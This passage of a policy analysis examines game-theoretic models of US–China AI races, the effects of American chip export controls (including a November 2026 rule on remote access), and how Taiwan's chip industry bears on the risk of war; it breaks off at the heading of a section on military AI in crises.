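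It is unclear how much diplomacy could change W, because W combines hostility, how much the loser benefits from the winner's discoveries, and how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military advantage. A summit might affect the first two but would do little about the third.

The table also shows that doubling the uncertainty, σ, lowers both thresholds more than reducing W to 0.7 does. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always wins in their equations, and a higher σ only makes shortcuts less decisive. The thresholds also depend on their assumption that racing carries a 15% risk. If the risk were 5% and racing gained correspondingly less speed, two equal states with W at 1 would pause together only if C were above about 2.9.

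Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived C is rising, citing public letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and largely from Western countries. Trump's resistance to guardrails in 2026 suggests that public alarm does not reliably change what a government does.

### When a follower gambles

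In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. But if a follower can get lucky, a moderate lead may be riskier than none. Suppose Δ is 0.2, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 3. The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway. The follower has only a 12% chance of winning if it also pauses, but a 38% chance if it races, so it races. The overall chance of catastrophe is then nearly 6%. Two equal states with the same fear of losing control could both pause if they trusted each other, and there would be no risk.

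Two changes would remove most of this danger. Lowering W to 0.7 would persuade the follower to pause. Raising the lead to 0.5 would leave it racing with only a 3% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe would fall below half a per cent. (The units of Δ do not translate into months, so the model cannot say which of these leads a seven-month gap resembles.)

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a similar result with a model in which knowledge grows over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a safer version of a technology, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less well. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is far behind, that state does not gamble, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to stay in the race, and the shared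 risk falls when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near a finish line. Runners who are level may win honestly and those far behind give up, but one slightly behind can win only by cheating.

This complicates the argument for keeping China behind. A lead is safest when relations are good enough, or the gap is large enough, that the follower accepts it. If hostility is high and the gap is moderate, holding back a capable rival may encourage it to take the risks that the lead was meant to prevent.

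Stafford and colleagues also find that when safety research makes a technology safer, states are tempted to deploy a more powerful version of it, much as better brakes may encourage faster driving. Small safety improvements can therefore raise the total risk. When enmity is low, an improvement has to be larger before it does more good than harm, although higher enmity itself never reduces the risk in their model. Friendly governments that share safety techniques might therefore lose part of the benefit by deploying more powerful systems, which is a reason to agree on how they will use the techniques.

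### When a worse disaster does not discourage racing

Roussel and colleagues expect states to pause if they fear loss of control enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the formal model that compared AGI with a nuclear standoff, gives the opposite result for the final stage of a race. It assumes that a rival is about to deploy AGI and that the rival's system would be as dangerous as one's own. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage if it is not, I the cost of deployment and S the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The payoffs are:

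deploying first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

coming second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. If the winner takes everything, the state should deploy whenever V exceeds I/π. But the expected payoff from deploying is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys first even though its expected payoff is negative.

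With invented values of 10 for I, 1,000 for D and 80% for π, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If the disaster were ten times worse, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to about 2,500. Greater danger therefore widens the region in which going ahead is a bad bet, but does not delay anyone.

Distrust of the rival's competence makes the problem worse. Suppose a government thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then seems to prevent 100 points of expected damage, which exceeds the cost of 10, so the government would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Each government can believe this about the other. American claims that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions could add to the pressure to deploy first, even if they are true. Sharing safety methods would reduce that pressure by making the rival's system safer.

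Sharing the prize could close the suicide region, but with these numbers the loser would need about 49% of the prize. An easier way out is to question the assumption that the rival will deploy. If waiting means that nobody deploys a dangerous system this year, a government no longer faces the damage whether it deploys or waits, so fear of disaster can restrain it again. The paper notes that RAND's model of an earlier stage, when states are still choosing whether to race, allows stable restraint if the harm from misalignment is greater than the first mover's advantage. Better relations would therefore probably do more good before a final sprint than during one.

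### What the models assume

In all these models, reducing enmity or the winner's advantage lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result follows partly from the modellers' assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no enmity loses nothing when a rival succeeds, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. The models are more useful for showing when hostility has a large effect on risk and when it has a small one.

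Developers may also rush for reasons other than hostility. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who don't dislike each other and who copy whichever strategy is most successful. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, then in a short race for a large prize, everyone would be better off developing safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between those figures, unsafe developers take over without any hostility. In a long race, where the steady income along the way is worth more than the final prize, safe developers do better. This supports the view that commercial competition could produce much of the danger by itself, especially if developers think AGI is near.

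Most of the models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Real governments contain agencies and politicians with different aims, and companies do most of the AI development. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party may care more about the next election than about the national interest. A president could sincerely lower his estimate of W after a summit without changing any laboratory's decisions.

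The models also assume that competitors understand the danger that hostility leads them to accept. A government that wrongly thinks the danger is close to zero may race even against a country it likes. Calmer relations would do little to correct that mistake unless they also brought better evidence about AI safety.

The models treat hostility as a fixed input, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect a race to worsen existing tensions. If tension and racing increase each other, the models probably understate both the danger of starting a race and the benefit of an early agreement.

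### What the nuclear build-up can show

The Cold War is a long case of hostile states developing a dangerous technology. Clare cites growth in the world's nuclear stockpile from about 300 warheads in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. That is an average of roughly 16% a year, and it is good evidence that rivals can keep building weapons long after they have enough to destroy each other. The link between hostility and the pace of the buildup is less clear, because the world total kept growing through the détente of the 1970s.

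The number of warheads also doesn't directly measure how carefully people handled them. If engineers had made each warhead 90% less likely to cause an accident, a stockpile more than 200 times as large as in 1950 would still have produced over 20 times as many accidents, but with a 99.9% reduction it would have produced fewer than in 1950.

Decisions about how to deploy the weapons are better evidence. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended war, but accepted the risk to improve the chance of stopping an invasion. He kept the decision secret, so he was not trying to deter the Soviet Union with it. Keeping missiles on high alert involved a similar choice between readiness and safety. These cases show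 a hostile government accepting a danger it understood, much as the models predict. But the United States also fitted weapons with locks against unauthorised use, so rivalry did not prevent every precaution.

Unlike the modelled AI race, the arms build-up had no finish line. Neither superpower could win outright by building another thousand warheads, because the other could still retaliate. The race to build the first atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear that Nazi Germany would get one first. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the United States was still at war with Japan and went ahead.

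## Do export controls on chips raise or lower the danger?

The United States tries to hold China back in AI mainly through export controls on chips. Large models need thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made in Taiwan. Exporters need a US government licence to ship the best of these chips to China, and for years the government refused such licences by default.

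Supporters of the controls argue that limiting China's access to chips slows its progress, which widens the American lead and gives Washington something to offer in negotiations. Critics argue that Beijing sees the controls as containment and responds by speeding up its own chip industry and cutting off minerals that American factories need. As the two economies come to depend less on each other, they add, each government has less to lose in a confrontation. Both arguments can be partly right, because controls could slow China and anger it at the same time.

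### From selling chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). That document was part of a second round, which BIS said would restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes a third round in December 2024, which tightened the rules on chipmaking and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

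The Trump administration's policy has been less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the default of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800.

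Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether renting counted, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies.

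The interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap, so that existing restrictions are not "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

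According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share workloads count as one, and chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer. Suppliers must also get licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

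A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished one. The rule should therefore slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had backed a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. BIS now maintains that they have been illegal since 2023.

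### How far the controls have slowed China

The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the large AI clusters in its data, and China about 15%. It counted machines by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that served Chinese customers did not count as Chinese. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which also suggests a large shortage. American companies also have far more capital, so the controls can't explain the whole difference.

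The Institute's estimate also gives a rough idea of how much the November rule could add to the American lead. Leaving distillation aside, it implies that each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds a little over three months. If Chinese laboratories rent a third of their computing power abroad and lose access to all of that third, they would fall nearly two months further behind. If they rent only a tenth, they would fall about two weeks further behind. No reliable figure for the share they rent is public, and laboratories that lose rented chips may turn to smuggled or domestic ones.

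Smuggling was already substantial before the rule. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Smuggling and domestic production were on a similar scale, so enforcement mattered about as much as the progress of Chinese factories. Both figures are now old, and Chinese output has probably grown.

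Leaks like these make it hard to judge how well the controls work. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, but over that time Chinese laboratories could rent American chips in Malaysia and buy smuggled ones at home. Critics take the laboratories' record as proof that controls don't work, but it reflects porous controls and is weaker evidence of how the laboratories would fare under tight ones.

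### Whether controls built China's chip industry

Trump himself has made the critics' point about self-sufficiency. On 20 November he said he wanted China to get only "older chips", but that if America won't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

China could have bought more H200 chips after Washington relaxed its policy on them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop competing chips, Mint reported. If he is right, selling chips does not keep China dependent on American suppliers. The 2022 controls may well have persuaded Beijing that those suppliers were unreliable, but relaxing the controls a little over three years later has not changed its mind. That weakens the case for selling more chips.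 It also weakens the controls as a bargaining tool, because Beijing will concede less to get chips it intends to replace.

Bessent is not a neutral witness, and he gave no figures. Orders could also be low because Chinese companies preferred to rent newer chips abroad. The November rule will help show which explanation matters more. If renting was the reason, companies that lose their rented capacity should start ordering H200s, unless Beijing stops them. If orders stay low, the push for domestic chips is probably the stronger cause.

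### Retaliation through minerals

China's best means of retaliation is its hold on minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It has responded to recent controls in different ways:

| American step | China's response | Talks |
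|---|---|---|
| December 2024: tighter chipmaking controls, 140 additions to the blacklist | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | A tariff war follows in 2025, with a truce that October |
| September 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries | Broadens its rare-earth restrictions in October | Trump and Xi agree the truce within weeks |
| November 2026: rule on remote access | Threatens countermeasures, then keeps the minerals ban suspended | Trump and Xi meet three days after the rule's release |

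Chip controls prompted only some of China's restrictions on mineral exports. The December 2024 ban was retaliation for the Biden administration's chip curbs. But China first restricted seven rare earths in April 2025 after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The damage has also outlasted the truce. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, notes in a Voice of America report that China still bans exports of the affected minerals to American military users. Such shortages could affect the military balance, so critics are right to say they harm security as well as commerce.

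China's Foreign Ministry responded in November by calling the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January.

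Beijing may have held back because it did not see the rule as Trump's own choice. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting after the Commerce Department had resisted tougher controls for months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of controls, had also just resigned in a scandal, though he was back in the job a week after the rule came out. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that these divisions gave Beijing a reason to stay close to Trump, and that new rare-earth controls would have wrecked the truce. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, likewise blamed domestic pressure and infighting between departments, though he still called the policy technological containment.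 Beijing's view of how hostile a control is seems to depend partly on who it thinks is behind it.

### What controls do to talks

Tighter controls have not stopped the two presidents from meeting. Joe Biden and Xi met within six weeks of both the October 2022 and October 2023 rules. The latest rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, they reached an understanding on military AI. Trump announced afterwards that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. China's published account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

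This is good evidence against the fear that every new control will end cooperation on AI. It is weaker evidence that the controls do no harm, because the Shenzhen understanding required little of either side. Beijing may accept a general principle about human control but refuse more intrusive measures, such as inspections of its data centres, while Washington is trying to cut off its chips. The timing also made it easy for China to hold back. The trade truce expires on 10 January and the suspension of the mineral ban on 27 January, and the deadline for existing data centres is 17 February. Washington has announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China could still retaliate once it sees how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

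Supporters also hope to trade the controls for concessions, as Washington has done more than once. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on exports of chip-design software to China as part of a trade understanding that also covered rare earths. That September BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes as closing a loophole. Barely a month later Bessent announced that BIS would suspend the change for a year as part of trade negotiations, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). China suspended its own new restrictions in the same truce. Controls can therefore win concessions, but Washington mostly got relief from Chinese restrictions, several of which had followed American ones, and it got no commitment on AI safety.

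The two benefits that supporters claim are also in tension, because Washington can either keep a control to hold China back or give it up in exchange for a concession. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", and added that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Beijing has little reason to offer concessions for something that Washington will never sell. As a compromise, Washington could withhold the newest chips and bargain with older ones. Trump hinted at something similar when he told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, but he did not ask for anything in return.

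### Losing a shared dependence

When each country relies on the other, both have reasons to avoid a fight. China wants American chips and the United States wants Chinese minerals, so either can hurt the other's industry without military force. Both governments are now trying to reduce this dependence. China is building its own chips, and days before the Shenzhen summit Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

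The events of 2025 partly support the critics. Chinese mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war, and the prospect of more American chip controls gives Beijing a reason to preserve the truce. Dependence restrained both governments, but it also frightened them, which is why they are spending so much to end it. A government that fears it will soon lose its supplies may even act earlier in a crisis. Dependence therefore restrains rivals best when both expect the trade to continue, and each new control weakens that expectation.

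### Findings that would bear on total risk

A longer Chinese lag would show that the controls limit China's capability, but not that they make the world safer. In the race models of Stafford and colleagues, a capable and hostile follower takes more risks when it is somewhat behind than when it is level. If controls widened Chinese labs' lag from seven months to ten, they could therefore raise the chance that one of those labs loses control of a system, even though its systems would be weaker.

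The behaviour of laboratories would be better evidence. The November rule will affect some Chinese laboratories much more than others, depending on how much computing power they rent abroad. If those that lose the most cut back their safety testing and the others don't, scarcity is making them less careful. If they simply release models later, the rule has given American companies more time. The controls could be credited with making American AI safer only if those companies used their wider lead to delay releases for testing longer than they did in 2026.

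The clearest evidence of how export controls affect the risk of war would come from how Beijing organises AI. If the government took central control of computing power, or made laboratories as secret as a weapons programme, soon after the rule began to have an effect, critics could argue that controls had created the state-led race they were meant to help the United States win. Such a race would raise the risk of preventive war and make it harder to tell an accident from an attack. If Beijing kept treating AI as an industrial technology through several more rounds of controls, the fear of provoking it would look exaggerated.

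Export controls on chips could make it easier for terrorists to misuse AI. Chinese developers short of chips have worked hard on efficiency, and many publish their models' weights. If dangerous capabilities run on cheap hardware sooner as a result, controls aimed at a state could help much smaller groups, and would also make chips less useful for verifying an agreement. Few people measure this effect when they judge the controls, but researchers could do so by comparing how quickly Chinese and American developers reduce the computing power needed for the same dangerous task. Faster Chinese progress that began before 2022 would suggest that ordinary competition was the cause, while progress that sped up after each tightening would count against the controls.

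## How Taiwan links chip supply to the risk of war

American export controls on chips can work only because very few factories make the best chips, and most of those factories are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy off its coast, as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by Nvidia and other companies, is the main producer of the advanced chips behind the AI boom, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026).

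The most often quoted estimate is that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, but it is based on data from 2019. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since, because TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024. In April 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected Arizona to eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity for its most advanced chips. TSMC then planned to invest $165 billion there, and the plan has since grown to $265 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

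Trump said in July 2026 that the larger plan would give the United States 50% of the chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). He counted 16 plants that the company is building or planning on the island, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*. His count includes packaging plants, which join processors to memory. AI chips need this packaging, so a processor made in Arizona still depends on Taiwan if it has to be packaged there.

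### Whether chips protect the island

According to the "silicon shield" argument, named after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison, Taiwan's chip industry makes an attack less likely. China buys large numbers of Taiwanese chips, so a war that stopped the factories would hurt its own economy. The United States and its allies need the chips too, which gives them a reason to defend the island.

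China depends less on the most advanced Taiwanese chips than it used to, because Washington restricts their sale and Beijing is building its own industry. China would still lose a lot in a war. TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy under licence or rent abroad, and Chinese exporters put simpler Taiwanese chips into phones and machinery. But a war wouldn't deprive China of chips that Washington already withholds, so each tightening of export controls slightly weakens China's incentive to avoid a war over Taiwan. That effect has to be weighed against whatever the controls add to the American lead in AI.

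America's need for Taiwan's chips has grown with its spending on AI, and Washington is trying to reduce it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a Taipei trade show in September that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". Moving factories to Arizona would limit the damage a war could do to the chip supply, but it would also give Washington less reason to prevent one. If the move halved the number of chips lost in a war, the expected loss of chips would rise only if the chance of war more than doubled. But a war between nuclear powers would have far worse results than lost chips, so even a small increase in its likelihood could outweigh the benefit. Chew (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* that the island has military as well as economic value for Washington, so the increase may be very small.

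Critics of the shield also doubt that trade prevents wars when leaders care enough about something else. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was its biggest gas customer. Others worry that the factories make Taiwan worth seizing. That seems less likely, because the factories rely on machines, chemicals and software from the United States, Europe and Japan. An invader would probably capture plants that it couldn't run. A government might still attack to deny the chips to its rival.

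### Why a state might fight early

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a peaceful deal, but if one is growing stronger, it cannot reliably promise to keep the deal once it has the power to demand more. Its rival may then start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. 80,000 Hours lists commitment problems among five causes of war identified by the economist Chris Blattman. The others are uncertainty, misperception, leaders who escape the costs of war, and intangible aims such as honour.

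Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government values what is in dispute at 100. It has a 50% chance of winning a war now and expects only a 30% chance in five years, and a war would cost it 15 at either time. Fighting now is worth 50 − 15, or 35. If it waits, it can expect a peaceful settlement worth about 30, in line with its weaker position. It therefore does better by fighting now. With settlements of this kind, a state gains from an early war if

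(chance of winning now − chance later) × value of the prize > cost of the war

Here the left side is 20 and the right side is 15. A settlement worth 40 would leave both sides better off than fighting. But a rival that promised this could reopen the deal in five years and insist on 30, so the government has little reason to believe the promise.

AI matters here because it could produce an unusually large and lasting shift in power. Chip controls can also affect the choice between fighting now and waiting. Suppose the government expects its chance of winning to fall by only 13 points if it waits, and counts the losses from a war as equal to 15 points, so waiting is slightly better. If lost chips account for 5 of those 15 points, and export controls have already reduced that loss to 2, the total falls to 12 and fighting now becomes the better choice.

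Nuclear weapons change the result much more. A 5% chance of a nuclear exchange that does 1,000 in damage adds 50 to the expected damage from war, for a total of 65. A state with a 50% chance of winning can lose at most 50 by waiting, so no shift in power would justify an attack. An attack could be justified only if a government believed that its rival's AI threatened its survival, which would make the stakes much higher than 100.

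Leaders would also have to be fairly sure that the shift was coming. In the earlier example of a war that costs 15, suppose AI will either cut the government's chance of winning from 50% to 10% or have no effect. Fighting now makes sense only if the government thinks the drop is more than 37.5% likely. Fearon is sceptical about so large a shift. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, even with superintelligence. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to act in a crisis.

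Beijing could in principle attack Taiwan to slow American AI, since American laboratories rely on TSMC's best chips more than Chinese laboratories do. This would be a very violent form of the sabotage that supporters of deterrence have in mind. But Beijing would have reason to attack only if it expected to fall permanently behind, and if it thinks its chip industry and navy are catching up, it has a reason to wait. Rendall and colleagues describe a more plausible danger, that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

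### What a war would do to AI development

If the factories stopped, companies could still train models in existing data centres, but new data centres would have to wait for chips. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories normally double their computing power every year, and a war stops American growth for two years while Chinese factories sustain China's growth. The estimated sixteenfold American advantage would shrink to fourfold. If each doubling is worth a little over three months of lead, the United States would lose six or seven months, leaving distillation aside. This is close to the worst case for the United States, because China would also lose its rented and smuggled chips, and a war could cut off materials that Chinese factories need.

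A chip shortage might lower the risk of losing control of AI by giving safety researchers more time with each generation of models. Unlike an agreed slowdown, though, a wartime shortage would probably lead governments to claim scarce chips for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to skip safety tests or shut out independent evaluators. Researchers would also look for ways to do more with fewer chips. When the factories reopened, those methods would run on a sudden supply of new hardware, and capabilities could jump.

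A war over Taiwan would probably end talks on AI at once. Even in peacetime, China left climate talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2022 and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Enemies sometimes keep an emergency line open during a war, but they are very unlikely to share safety research or admit inspectors to each other's data centres.

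The effects therefore depend heavily on how long the conflict lasts. A blockade of a few weeks would hardly slow AI development, because companies could use chips they had already received, but it could end cooperation for years. A long war would slow development much more, but it would also give military programmes more time to cut corners and the two countries more chances to escalate to nuclear weapons. The slowdown seems unlikely to make up for the other dangers, whatever the length of the conflict.

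### What the two presidents said about Taiwan in 2026

In Beijing in May, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded that US policy was unchanged and that taking Taiwan by force would be "a terrible mistake", according to AP's *China’s Xi warns Trump that differences over Taiwan could lead to conflict* (2026). Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reports that after the visit Trump said he was holding back a roughly $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he called a "very good negotiating chip".

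At the White House in September, Xi asked the United States to oppose "Taiwan independence" and handle the issue with caution to lay a foundation for "strategic cooperation", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also called for continued dialogue on AI. Together, these remarks suggest that Beijing could again suspend other talks if a dispute over Taiwan became serious. The White House fact sheet on the talks did not mention Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Washington's envoy to Beijing said that US policy had not changed, but the arms package was still on hold days later, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

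In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged Washington to do the "right thing" on Taiwan, and according to China, Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains that this is Washington's long-standing wording, and that it is weaker than saying the United States "opposes" independence, as Beijing wants. Taiwan's stock market fell 4.4% that day.

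These meetings probably lowered the immediate danger. If Beijing thinks American support for Taiwan is weakening, it has a reason to wait for a better deal. The danger could return if Beijing came to see Trump's presidency as a brief opportunity that would end with the next president. According to The Straits Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, Trump says Xi told him China will not attack while Trump is in office, but Beijing has never confirmed this. Any such promise would expire when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

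### How Beijing is likely to decide

In March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, had no fixed timetable for unification and preferred to achieve it without force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agencies also said Chinese officials considered an amphibious invasion "extremely challenging", with a high risk of failure. In late 2025 the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The two judgements are compatible because one concerns China's plans and the other its capabilities. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, told Fox News (*US intel softens on China threat*) that intentions "can change in a New York second" and that military spending is a better guide.

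Recent warnings concern 2028, when Taiwan elects its president. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that by October US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because anti-corruption purges had set back the Chinese military. Beijing might turn to force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which it regards as separatist, won a fourth term in a row. Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione* reports that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, gave a similar warning in late November and called China "very prepared". On 3 November, about two weeks before the friendly meeting in Shenzhen, Taiwan's national security chief had counted more than 100 Chinese naval and other government vessels across the region.

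*The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026) reports that American agencies expect Beijing to weigh its military readiness, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention. Chips are not among these factors, which supports the objection that China's policy on Taiwan is driven by sovereignty and domestic politics, and that chips are secondary. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than TSMC, and Beijing shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s, long before Taiwan made advanced chips. A leader who regards unification as part of "national rejuvenation" may accept economic losses that would deter a government seeking profit.

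The objection is probably right about Beijing's motives, and it weakens both the silicon shield argument and the fear that Beijing would start a war to stop American AI. Beijing could still start a preventive war if another election convinced it that it was losing Taiwan for good. Chips could also influence Beijing indirectly, by changing its estimate of whether the United States would fight. Even a war fought purely over sovereignty would stop Taiwan's chip factories and end US–China talks on AI.

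## Military AI in a crisis

A crisis over Taiwan could become a war that neither government planned. For example, ships could collide during a blockade, and each side could mistake the other's response for the start of an attack. AI could make such mistakes more likely by changing what leaders believe and giving them less time to check it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It predicts that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through arms racing and miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments will keep the launch decision in human hands. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and they think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing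 ground.

### How leaders could misjudge a crisis

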